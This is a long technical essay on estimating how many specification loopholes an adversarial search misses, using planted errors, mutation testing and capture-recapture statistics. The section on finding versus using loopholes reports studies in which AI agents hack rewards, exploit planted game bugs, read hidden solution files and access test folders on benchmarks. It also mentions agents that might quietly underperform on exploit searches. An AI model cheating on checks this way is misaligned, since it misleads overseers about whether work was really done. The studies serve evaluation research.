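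Suppose instead that only one random run in 1,000 is a witness. Ten random runs then have about a 1% chance of exposing the error, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. A search that reliably finds a witness in 100 runs clearly outperforms random sampling. The experimenter can give random sampling the same budget as the main search and separately report the main search's detection rate on the errors that random sampling misses.

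Older results show how well random sampling can do. In *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018), random sampling found a violation in 214 of 350 trials, with at most 300 simulations per trial. A standard optimiser found a violation in 296 of the 350. The optimiser looks only moderately better partly because so many of the trials were easy.

**Robustness-guided falsification.** This kind of search measures each run's robustness, the margin by which it satisfies the specification. If a car must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds, the robustness is 120 minus its top speed in that time. A run that peaks at 119.6 scores +0.4, and one that peaks at 120.2 violates the specification and scores −0.2. The search changes the inputs to push the robustness below zero.

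Searching for runs with low robustness works well when the rule to be broken is in the specification, but a deleted clause contributes nothing to the robustness. With G ¬h in place, the robustness could include the robot's distance from the hazard zone and guide the search towards the zone. Deleting the clause removes that guidance. The method is better suited to finding wrong thresholds. If the robot should stay 2 metres from the zone but the specification requires only 0.2, runs that barely satisfy the specification are witnesses. A low detection rate for deleted clauses may therefore reflect the method rather than how well the loopholes are hidden.

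The experimenter, who has both specifications, can use the same technique to find out whether a missed witness was within reach. Let ρ(μ) be a run's robustness for the changed specification and ρ(φ) its robustness for the reference. The run is a witness if

min(ρ(μ), −ρ(φ)) > 0,

so an informed search can try to make this quantity as large as possible. If it finds a witness within the same budget and the search under test doesn't, the missing ingredient was probably knowing what to look for. Bartocci and colleagues used an informed search like this, which knew where each error was. It exposed all 47 errors in the transmission with four tests and all 83 in the elevator control with twelve.

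Different searches can also miss very different things. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues asked a language model to break 21 temporal-logic specifications. The model was given the specification, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of its last ten simulations. The table compares the model with random sampling and the best competition tool on four of the specifications. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and the average number of simulations they took.

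| Specification | Random, up to 1,500 simulations | Language model, up to 100 | Best competition tool, up to 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed limit (AT1) | 0 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) |
| Car's gear changes (AT54) | 3 (932) | 0 | 10 (2.4) |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 10 (38.6) | 1 (97) | 10 (2.0) |
| Chain of cars (CC4) | 0 | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) |

The language model broke the speed limit on its first try every time, because it could infer that a car goes fastest at full throttle. Random sampling never did. For the neural-network controller, random sampling succeeded every time, after about 39 simulations on average, while the model failed in nine of ten attempts with a limit of 100 simulations. Overall, the model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 specifications. All of these searches were given the specification to violate, which is an easier task than looking for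 a loophole.

**Trained policies.** A policy trained on the changed specification may miss a loophole because honest behaviour earns just as much, as Bacchiani's theorem shows. It may also be too weak to exploit the loophole. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents of varying capability on them. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short commutes, but the faulty reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped their car on the ramp to avoid slowing the traffic. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck.

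The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it fell abruptly once agents reached a certain level of capability, so an experimenter who tried only weaker agents could have recorded misses. Five out of nine isn't a detection rate, because Pan and colleagues didn't establish how many of the faulty rewards opened a loophole. In one Atari game, some agents exploited a simulator bug that nobody had planted.

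Chance also affects how soon a model learns to exploit a loophole. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which language models learned to write code in environments with known loopholes, and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts exploited the loophole. When they used the median time from five runs to predict the median from five others with identical settings, the prediction was off by 24% on average. A model that rarely used the loophole at the start sometimes reached the 50% rate sooner than one that used it often. An experimenter therefore needs several training runs for each planted error, and a run that ends early may miss a loophole that the model would have exploited later.

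### Finding a loophole and being willing to use it

Experiments that plant opportunities to cheat usually can't tell an agent that overlooked a loophole from one that declined to use it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports such an experiment with text games, including Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. In some games the researchers planted a bug in the code, such as one that allowed a larger disk to sit on a smaller one. In others they hid a file with the solution. Software automatically recorded whether an agent exploited the bug or opened the file. Each session was three games in a row. On average across 12 models, agents exploited a bug in 34.8% of sessions and read a hidden solution in 12.7%.

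These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56% of sessions. GPT-5.4 never read them but still exploited bugs in 28% of sessions, so how often a model read hidden solutions poorly predicted how often it exploited bugs.

Neither figure measures how well the agents find flaws. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that the game completed short guesses with letters from the secret word. It decided not to exploit this because doing so would break the rules, and instead considered looking for where the game stored the word. In a count of exploited bugs, this would be a miss, even though the agent had understood the bug. The count could also be too high, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

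Another test in the same study varied how well the solution file was hidden. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt stated where it was, but never when they had to list the files in their own folder to discover it. This suggests that they were willing to use the file but didn't look for it. The comparison is imperfect because an agent may take the prompt's mention of the file as permission to read it.

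The later version for command-line tasks, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, shows how strongly instructions affect the results. The researchers put a folder with the solution and the tests into each of 89 tasks and ran five models with five sets of instructions. The table shows how often the models used the folder under four of those sets.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid an unspecified vulnerability | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
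|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, one vague warning cut the rate by almost half. The warning can hardly have made them worse at finding a folder, so they probably became less willing to cheat. The true rates of cheating may be higher than those measured, because the software records only the planted opportunities.

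A model that cheats more often than others can even be worse at deliberate attacks. Without a warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the folder more often than GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5. But when *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* had all three deliberately attack Terminal Bench checkers without further help, Gemini was the least successful by a wide margin. The two experiments used different flaws and partly different tasks, but an experimenter who picked a searcher by how often it cheats might well choose the worst of the three.

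Instructions to report flaws would separate the two. The experimenter can run the same planted errors under three sets of instructions:

- **Do the task.** The share of loopholes the agent uses reflects both ability and willingness.
- **Report any way to pass without doing the task, with a concrete example.** Reporting a loophole is now the honest thing to do, so the share of loopholes reported mainly reflects ability.
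- **Do the task, with a description of the loophole.** The agent no longer has to find anything, so the share it uses mainly reflects willingness, plus the skill needed to carry out the exploit.

If an agent reports 80 of 100 planted loopholes when asked to look for them, but uses only 20 when asked to do the task, its detection rate as a search tool is 80%. The 20% helps predict how it would behave in ordinary use. A report should count only if it includes a witness that passes the scoring checks. An agent may refuse to look for exploits, or make little effort without admitting it, so the experimenter should record refusals separately and try several wordings of the request.

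Neither hack-verifiable study included an instruction to report flaws, but agents sometimes do so unprompted. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the planted tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The software recorded a hack, but a developer who wants to learn about flaws would have considered the report a success.

### The closest experiments

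No published study appears to have planted errors in temporal-logic objectives and reported what share of them an adversarial search exposed. The closest studies examine other kinds of errors. In *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018), the errors were in the implementations, and tests derived from a temporal-logic specification caught 52 of the 73 faulty ones (71%). *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) includes changes to an agent's reward, such as adding random noise. Noise makes the reward less reliable, but it doesn't leave out a requirement, an omission an agent could exploit.

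Running a search on real checking programs doesn't show what share of their loopholes it finds. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports exploits in 323 of 1,968 agent tasks (16%), but nobody knows how many of the other tasks also have loopholes.

Ray's experiment with paired checkers has the most similar design. The search found an exploit within two queries in 98 of 100 trials with requests to software tools, about the same as the 94 of 100 with arithmetic answers.

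These numbers mostly reflect how easy the bugs were to exploit. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers and 87% of wrong tool requests of the kinds Ray generated. If the search's fixed pool of templates was similar, at least one of two random picks from its wrong answers would have been accepted about 97% of the time for arithmetic and 98% for tool requests. The experiment shows that bugs like these are dangerous, because even a crude search exploits them, but it can't show how a search would do on a loophole that only one run in 1,000 reveals.

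Görz and colleagues' study of fuzzers is the best large-scale example of this measurement, although its errors were planted in ordinary programs rather than formal specifications. The best fuzzer, AFL++, exposed 8.8% of the 141,278 planted errors, and the other three exposed between 7.5% and 8.7%. AFL++ reached the location of 30.9% of the errors and exposed 28.3% of those. Evaluating all four fuzzers took about 16 years of processor time.

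Inputs that AFL++ had already generated on the unchanged programs exposed 94.4% of the errors it found, so finding those errors took no further search. The fuzzers missed many errors because they mainly detect crashes. When the researchers examined 100 errors that had survived 24 hours of fuzzing, 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways that were unlikely to make it crash. Adding a tool that detects memory errors raised the share of errors that AFL++ found only from 8.8% to 9.1%. An adversarial search for loopholes faces a similar problem, because a robot that takes the short cut through the hazard zone still delivers its parcel and satisfies the changed specification, so nothing appears to have gone wrong.

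## Estimating how many loopholes were missed

Suppose an experimenter plants 60 errors, screening shows that 40 of them open a loophole, and the search produces a witness for 30 of those 40. The detection rate is 75%. Including the other 20 errors in the denominator would give a misleading 50%.

The 75% is itself uncertain, because another 40 errors of the same kinds would probably have given a slightly different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If the search finds k of n errors and r = k/n, the interval runs between the two values of

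(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It contains every true detection rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the expected one. For 30 out of 40, it runs from about 60% to 86%.

A simpler formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, but it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the search found all 40 errors, this formula would give an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%. Scholz (2007) derives the "exact" bounds of Clopper and Pearson, which guarantee at least the stated confidence. For 30 out of 40, they run from about 59% to 87%, slightly wider than the Wilson interval.

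Planting more errors narrows the interval. If the search found 300 out of 400, the Wilson interval would run from 71% to 79%. However, the formula assumes that each error is found or missed independently of the others. Suppose the 40 errors sit in eight clauses, five to a clause, and the search finds either all five errors in a clause or none of them. The experimenter then has only eight independent results, six of them successes, and the interval widens to about 41% to 93%.

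### Mills's error seeding

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s that testers could use planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program contained. He borrowed the idea from wildlife surveys, in which a biologist catches some animals, marks and releases them, and later catches a second sample. If a quarter of the second sample is marked, the whole population is probably about four times the number of animals marked. Mills's version adds marked individuals, the planted errors, to the population instead of marking existing ones.

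If a search finds planted and indigenous errors equally often, the share it finds should be about the same in both groups. This gives the formula

indigenous total ≈ indigenous found × planted ÷ planted found.

Suppose the search with the 75% detection rate also finds 9 indigenous errors that open loopholes. The estimated total is 9 × 40 ÷ 30 = 12, so the search probably missed about 3. If the 20 unusable errors were left in, the estimate would be 9 × 60 ÷ 30 = 18, and the search would appear to have missed 9.

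The formula is sensitive to small changes in the counts. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, gives the example of a program with 80 errors of its own and 20 planted ones. A tester finds 25 errors. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula gives the correct answer of 80. If 6 are planted, it gives 63, and if 4 are, it gives 105.

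The 1977 report also recommends adding one to each count, which almost removes the formula's tendency to overestimate. Let s be the number of errors found, t the number planted and c the number of planted errors found. The adjusted total, planted errors included, is

(s + 1)(t + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1.

In the loophole example, s is 39, t is 40 and c is 30, so the adjusted total is 51.9. Subtracting the 40 planted errors leaves 11.9, almost the same as before. The adjustment matters more when the search finds very few planted errors, and if it finds none, the original formula divides by zero.

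Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to get correct confidence limits from Mills's method, both for testing with a fixed sample size and for sequential testing, where the results so far determine when to stop. In the loophole example, the experimenter can find the limits by trying each possible number of indigenous errors. The search found 39 errors, 9 of them indigenous. If the draft had 20 indigenous errors and the search was equally likely to find any error, planted or not, the chance that 9 or fewer of its 39 finds would be indigenous is 2.3%. That is below 2.5%, so a 95% interval excludes 20. With 19 indigenous errors the chance is 3.7%, so the interval includes 19. At the lower end, a draft with only the 9 indigenous errors already found would produce this result about 10% of the time. The interval runs from 9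 to 19, so the search may have missed between 0 and 10 indigenous errors.

Planting 400 errors instead of 40 would reduce the standard error of the estimated total only from about 2.3 to about 2.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of indigenous errors, which the experimenter can increase only by pooling several drafts.

### What the formula assumes

Mills's formula requires that the search find planted and indigenous errors at the same average rate. The usual way of running the search can easily break this condition. If the experimenter makes 40 versions of a draft, each with one planted error, every indigenous error appears in all 40. An indigenous error that the search has only a 10% chance of finding in one run then has a 98.5% chance of being found at least once. The experimenter should therefore count only the indigenous errors that the search finds in the unaltered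 draft, using the same budget as for each altered version.

The formula also assumes that finding one error doesn't change the chance of finding another. A language-model agent that finds one exploit may try similar ones, so its finds cluster and the confidence limits understate the true uncertainty. Errors can also interfere with each other. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test with 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task. The test used 408 versions of these programs, each with one planted error. Occasionally, the planted error corrected one that was already in the program.

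Something similar can happen in a specification. Suppose the experimenter takes the robot draft that omits the hazard zone, F d ∧ G(a → F s), and replaces a with h, so the last part becomes G(h → F s). The robot can now ignore alarms, but it must eventually stop after entering the hazard zone. The planted error therefore rules out some of the shortcuts that the indigenous error allowed.

The set of errors must also stay fixed during the measurement, which biologists call a closed population. Inspectors who all read the same document meet this condition. A developer who repairs each loophole as soon as the search reports it may violate it, because a repair can introduce a new error or remove one that nobody had noticed. A change to the environment may also make new loopholes feasible.

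Finally, the experimenter has to recognise when two finds come from the same error. Biologists have this problem when they identify animals by DNA from hair samples. Gosky (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis and Matching Errors in Closed Population Capture Recapture Models*, explains that the profiles of close relatives can look identical, which makes the population seem smaller than it is. Planted errors are easy to identify because each changed version of the specification contains only one. For indigenous errors, a workable rule is to count two witnesses as one find if the same repair to the specification would reject both. For example, if the robot drives through the hazard zone by two different routes, adding G ¬h rejects both runs, so they count as one find.

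### When the search finds no indigenous errors

If the search finds 30 of the 40 planted errors and no indigenous ones, the formula gives 0 × 40 ÷ 30 = 0. The result would also be 0 if the search had found only 1 of the 40, so a zero estimate is no evidence that the draft is sound. A more useful figure is the probability that the search would find no indigenous errors if the draft did contain some. If the draft contains k indigenous errors and the search finds each one independently with probability r, it misses them all with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. The table shows this probability for the 75% detection rate and for both ends of its interval.

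| Indigenous errors in the draft | Detection rate 60% | Detection rate 75% | Detection rate 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

At a detection rate of 75%, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the draft contains at most two indigenous errors that open loopholes. At 60%, the limit is three. Ruling out any such errors with the same confidence would require a detection rate of at least 95%.

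A search that finds nothing can also update an earlier estimate, as in the example at the start. At a 75% detection rate, a 50% chance that the draft contains a single error of this kind falls to 20%. It falls to 29% at the low end of the interval for the detection rate and to 12% at the high end.

Conversely, if a search finds every planted error, the formula implies that it has also found every indigenous one, even if the experimenter planted only one error. To deal with this, Mills added a second step, described in QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II*. The tester claims that there are at most N indigenous errors and searches until all M planted errors are found. If the search has found more than N indigenous errors by then, the claim is false. Otherwise, the tester calculates how likely the test was to expose a false claim.

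Suppose we claim that a draft has no indigenous errors, but it has one. If the search is equally likely to find the M + 1 errors in any order, the indigenous one comes last with probability 1/(M + 1). The test exposes the false claim with probability M/(M + 1), which is 50% with one planted error and 95% with 19. If we claim N indigenous errors and the draft has N + 1, the probability is M/(M + N + 1). However, few searches will find every planted error, and the calculation still assumes that indigenous errors are no harder to find than planted ones.

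### Errors of unequal difficulty

Suppose 30 of the 40 planted errors are easy to find and 10 are hard. The search finds 28 of the easy ones (93%) and 2 of the hard ones (20%), so it again finds 30 of the 40. If a quarter of the indigenous errors are also hard, the estimate of 12 is still reasonable. Mills's formula doesn't require all errors to be equally hard to find, as long as the planted and indigenous errors have the same mix of easy and hard ones.

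If half of the indigenous errors are hard, the search finds them at an average rate of

0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 20% ≈ 57%.

With nine errors found, the estimated total is then about 16, so the search probably missed about 7. That is more than twice as many as the unweighted formula gives.

This is the same weighting as for types of error, applied to classes of difficulty. Dividing the number of indigenous errors found by the weighted rate gives the corrected total. The experimenter needs each class's share of all indigenous errors, including those nobody has found. The errors found are a poor guide to these shares because easy errors are overrepresented among them. If 8 of 16 indigenous errors are hard, the search will typically find seven or eight easy ones and one or two hard ones. An experimenter who found seven easy and two hard errors and used those proportions as weights would get a rate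 of 77% and an estimate of about 12 instead of 16, which is no better than the uncorrected estimate.

Better weights can come from older drafts, if developers recorded the loopholes that people or other searches found in them, including those found only after release. Error counts from studies of common specification mistakes can also help.

The 1977 report describes two other ways to handle unequal difficulty. In one, which needs no shares, the experimenter applies Mills's formula to each class separately and adds the results. With seven easy and two hard finds, that gives 7 × 30 ÷ 28 = 7.5 easy errors and 2 × 10 ÷ 2 = 10 hard ones, or 17.5 in total. This method is weak for the hard class, where one fewer find would lower the estimate from 10 to 5 and no finds would make it zero.

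The other method uses the known share of errors in each class to estimate the number in a class that has too little data. If half of all indigenous errors are easy and the experimenter estimates that there are 7.5 easy ones, the total is about 15. This method only needs data from the class that has plenty, but it infers the number of hard errors from the shares without measuring it.

All three methods require the experimenter to sort errors into classes without considering whether the search under test found them. Otherwise "hard" would just mean "missed". The experimenter can sort errors by type, but in the experiment with 408 Pascal programs, errors of the same type could differ greatly in difficulty. Errors can also be sorted by the share of random runs that are witnesses. The experimenter can measure this share for a planted error, and also for a confirmed indigenous one by using the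 repaired specification as the reference.

The detection rate for hard errors is also usually estimated from too little data. In the example, the search found 2 of 10 planted hard errors, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 51%. Even if every other number were exact, the estimated total could range from about 12 to 18. Planting another 30 hard errors would therefore improve the estimate much more than planting another 30 easy ones.

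An overall difference in difficulty between planted and real errors is harder to correct. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites Musa and colleagues, who argued that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If this is also true of specifications, the detection rate for planted errors overstates the rate for real ones, and the estimated number of missed errors is too low, even within each class.

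### Estimates from several searches

Experimenters can avoid this objection by running several searches and planting no errors. They treat the errors that one search finds as the marked animals and count how many of them another search also finds. If one search finds 20 indigenous errors, another finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

This method is more vulnerable to unequal difficulty than Mills's. Suppose the drafts contain 50 easy errors, which each search finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Both searches find about 50 errors and share about 41, mostly easy ones. The estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 41 ≈ 61, but the true total is 100. Two runs of the same language model would probably also tend to miss the same errors, which lowers the estimate further. Searches that specialise in different kinds of errors find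 too few of the same ones, so the estimate is too high.

Briand and colleagues tested such estimates on documents with known defects. Software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. The researchers had put 15 to 29 defects back into the documents, all made during development or found in later stages. Six to eight people inspected each version alone. Briand and colleagues grouped the results into every possible team of two to six people and compared six ways of estimating the total number of defects.

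Most of the estimates were too low. The table gives the median error for three of the methods with small teams.

| What the method allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between inspectors or defects | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty | −52% | −28% |

Briand and colleagues considered a median error above 20% too large to be practical, and concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Some of the other methods had smaller median errors but occasionally failed badly, with one estimate 15 times the true number.

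With four or more inspectors, they recommend the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of distinct defects found by k inspectors and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of them found, since many such defects suggest that more remain. If four searches find 10 distinct errors and 4 of these turn up in only one search, the estimated total is 10 + ¾ × 4 = 13.

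Because the estimates were usually too low, Briand and colleagues tried scaling them up by the average shortfall on earlier documents, for teams of two and three. This failed because it increased the spread of the estimates along with their average. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the variance rose almost fourfold. Severe underestimates were still too low after scaling, and estimates that had been about right became too high.

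Walia and Carver's results also suggest caution. In *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (2008), they used requirements documents from a student project whose defects nobody had planted or put back. The estimates tended to be too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still helped in deciding whether to inspect again. In *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates Produced by Capture-Recapture* (2008), they found that a document needs at least 10 to 23 defects, depending on the method, for the estimates to be usable. A short temporal formula will rarely contain that many errors, which is another reason to pool drafts.

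These studies tested people reading requirements written in ordinary language. Running six automated searches is much easier than hiring six inspectors, but a person still has to confirm the indigenous errors that the searches find. The literature seems to contain no comparable test of either method on loopholes in formal specifications.

### When planting is worth the cost

Testers can also estimate how many errors remain from the rate at which new ones appear. If a search finds 30 errors in its first hour and 15 in its second, and the number keeps halving, it will find about 60 in total. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) examines how much planted errors improve such estimates. It compares designs in which testers remove each error they find with designs in which they also record when the program would have hit a known error again.

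Planting faults helps most when little testing has been done. In simulations with 400 real faults and enough testing to find about 18% of them, the removal design gave no finite estimate in 54% of trials. Planting 40 faults lowered this to 32% and reduced the theoretical standard error from 737 to 139.

The benefit of planting faults disappears once testing has found about two thirds of the faults. Planted faults still make the estimate more precise for a given amount of testing, but they also give testers more detections to handle. If handling a planted fault takes as much effort as handling a real one, as Lloyd and colleagues assumed, testers do about as well by leaving out the planted faults and using that effort to find more real ones.

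Planting errors in a specification may still be worthwhile at a detection rate of 75%, because a computer can score a planted error with almost no effort, while a person may need hours to confirm an indigenous one. Lloyd and colleagues warn that it may not be reasonable to assume both kinds take equal effort. Their method also treats all faults as equally easy to find. A search that has found nearly all the easy errors will slow down even if many hard ones remain, and an estimate based on that slowdown would miss them. Planted errors of known difficulty can show when this is happening.

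### Errors, loopholes and severity

All these methods estimate the number of errors that open loopholes, not the number of loopholes. One error can open many loopholes. In the earlier example with 64 possible traces, deleting the alarm clause opened 21, and in a real building the number of routes through an unprotected hazard zone is practically unlimited. Developers should therefore repair the error and not just block the route that the search found. Some loopholes need two errors together, and planting one error at a time doesn't measure how well the search finds those.

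An estimate of three missed errors doesn't show how much harm they could do. They might let the robot stop a little late after an alarm, or let it drive through an area where people are working. Severe errors aren't necessarily easier to find, so the overall detection rate may not apply to them. The experimenter can label each planted error by the worst behaviour it allows and report the detection rate for severe errors separately. But if only 8 of the 40 planted errors are severe and the search finds 4 of them, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 22% to 78%. If severe errors are the main concern, the experimenter should plant many more of them.

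## Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A search that finds 75% of planted errors might find 75% of real ones, or only 30%. Any estimate of how many loopholes the search missed depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. They can resemble real errors in several ways.

### Three meanings of resemblance

Suppose the robot's owner forgot the word "always" in the alarm clause and wrote a → F s instead of G(a → F s). A planted error can resemble this mistake in three ways:

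- **Text.** The planted error makes the same change to the formula, here the deletion of a G.
- **Behaviour.** The planted error makes the specification wrongly accept the same runs, even if its wording is quite different.
- **Difficulty.** The search finds a witness for the planted error as often as for the real one, even if the witnesses have nothing in common.

Two errors can be equally hard to find without sharing any behaviour. Suppose deleting either the hazard clause or the alarm clause alone creates an error that one random run in 1,000 exploits. Random sampling finds both errors equally often. But no run exploits both, because a run that exploits the missing hazard clause must still obey the alarm clause, and a run that exploits the missing alarm clause violates it.

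The detection rate for planted errors can be used to estimate the rate for real ones as long as both kinds are equally hard to find on average. If an experimenter knew that a search finds 75% of each, it wouldn't matter how the errors were worded or which runs they allowed. But difficulty is hard to observe for errors nobody has found yet, so similarities in wording and allowed runs are useful as indirect evidence that the two kinds are equally hard to find.

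Similar behaviour is better evidence than similar text that a planted error resembles a real one. If two faulty specifications accept the same feasible runs, their errors are equally hard to find for any search that only runs them, although a language model that reads the formula may do better with one wording. When comparing text, the experimenter can usually match only the type of edit, such as a missing "always", and errors of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty.

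How hard an error is to find also depends on the search method. Robustness-guided falsification is better suited to finding wrong thresholds than deleted clauses, so a set of planted errors may be as hard to find as real ones with one method and much easier with another.

### Evidence on difficulty

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared how hard planted and real faults in programs are to detect. Their main example was Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency with 38 recorded real faults. They generated faulty versions of it, called mutants, by changing constants and operators, negating conditions and deleting statements, and ran a tenth of them. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and recorded the share of mutants and of real faults that each set detected. The median share was 75% for the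 mutants and 76% for the real faults.

Seven smaller programs had no recorded real faults, only ones that people had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. The test sets detected a smaller share of these faults than of the mutants, with a gap of 6 to 34 percentage points and an average of 22. An experimenter who relied on hand-planted faults would therefore underestimate the tests' effectiveness.

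Much of this gap may come from how the faults were selected. The researchers who planted them had discarded about 38% of their candidates as too easy to detect and another 18% as too hard.

The close match for Space supports using generated errors, but Space is only one program. The match also contradicts the argument by Musa and colleagues that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. Whether that argument holds may depend on the program and on who or what plants the errors.

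### Evidence on coupling

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used much more data, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took a set of the developers' tests that missed it and added a test that detected it. If the added test also detected a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant. By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant.

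The criterion is lenient because killing one extra mutant is enough. A test that runs code no other test covers will also kill many mutants there, whatever the real fault was. Added tests that ran such code killed extra mutants in 94% of cases, with an average of 28. Added tests that ran only code already covered killed extra mutants in 59% of cases, with an average of 2.

Just and colleagues examined the other 95 faults by hand to see what kind of mutation operator would have been needed.

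| What was needed | Faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of an existing operator | 25 | Deleting a "return" statement; swapping two arguments |
| A new operator | 7 | Leaving out a call that makes text safe to display |
| No suitable operator found | 63 | An incorrect algorithm (37); unnecessary code (7); a call to a similar but wrong function (5) |

In most of the 63 cases, the developer had the wrong method in mind. The closest equivalent in a specification is a misunderstood requirement, and changing one symbol may not reproduce that kind of error.

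*Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults* (Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque, 2022) repeated the test with 337 faults from 15 projects in a newer version of Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults. Two mutation tools together produced coupled mutants for 80.7% of the faults, but for every mutation operator, fewer than 4% of the mutants were coupled to a real fault. The uncoupled faults usually had small fixes, and the operators had altered most of the code involved. Tests that kill the mutants can therefore miss a real fault even when it is small and in the same code.

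A coupling rate of 73% doesn't mean that a search would find 73% of real loopholes, or 73% as many real ones as planted ones. In software testing, the same tests run on all the mutants and on the real fault, so a test written for one may happen to catch another. A loophole search, however, starts again on each changed specification.

A second experiment by Just and colleagues is more relevant to comparing searches. They generated 35,141 test suites automatically and looked at 194 faults that some suites detected and others missed. For 182 of these faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even counting only mutants in code that both suites reached.

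Just and colleagues report an older, less favourable result. Namin and Kakarla repeated the Space experiment with another mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. The estimate of missed loopholes depends on the average detection rates for planted and real errors agreeing, which they can do even when this correlation is weak. A comparison of two searches is valid only if the search that does better on planted errors also does better on real ones.

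### Similar text and similar behaviour

Real faults rarely look like mutants. In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce analysed code changes from more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. Fixes typically changed three to four tokens (units of program text such as names and operators) and seldom matched a standard mutation operator. They also cite an early study of the typesetting program TeX that found only 21% of 296 errors involved a single token.

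The mismatch is larger for programs that train neural networks. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked 305 faults from five collections and found that the operators of an existing mutation tool could fully reproduce only 62 (20%). Excluding two collections whose faults the tool barely covers raises the share to 43%. The average fault also combined 1.8 separate mistakes, and a tool that can reproduce one mistake may lack an operator for another.

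To find out whether such differences matter, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, compared mutants with 592 real Java faults in both text and behaviour. For behaviour, they recorded which tests each faulty program failed. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of tests that two faulty programs fail, their similarity is

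|F₁ ∩ F₂| ÷ √(|F₁| × |F₂|),

where the bars mean "number of tests in". The score is 1 if both programs fail exactly the same tests and 0 if they fail none in common.

The same formula works for specifications if we replace failed tests with witnesses. In the earlier three-step example, the missing "always" opened 17 loopholes. Deleting the alarm clause opened the same 17 and 4 more, so the similarity is 17 ÷ √(17 × 21), or about 0.90. Inverting the implication opened 12 loopholes, 8 of which the missing "always" also opened, so their similarity is about 0.56. Deleting the clause changes more of the text than inverting the implication does, but its effect is closer to that of the missing "always".

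Ojdanic and colleagues found almost no relation between a mutant's textual similarity to a real fault and its behavioural similarity to that fault. The average behavioural similarity was 0.42 for the textually closest mutants, 0.40 for the most distant ones, and 0.41 for randomly chosen ones. For 417 of the 592 faults (70.5%), at least one mutant failed exactly the same tests as the real fault. Mutants with very different wording did so about as often as those with similar wording.

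In one example, a developer used a value without first checking whether it was missing. A simple mutation operator kept the check but replaced its condition with "true", so the program always used the value. The two faulty programs behaved identically, even though their text differed considerably.

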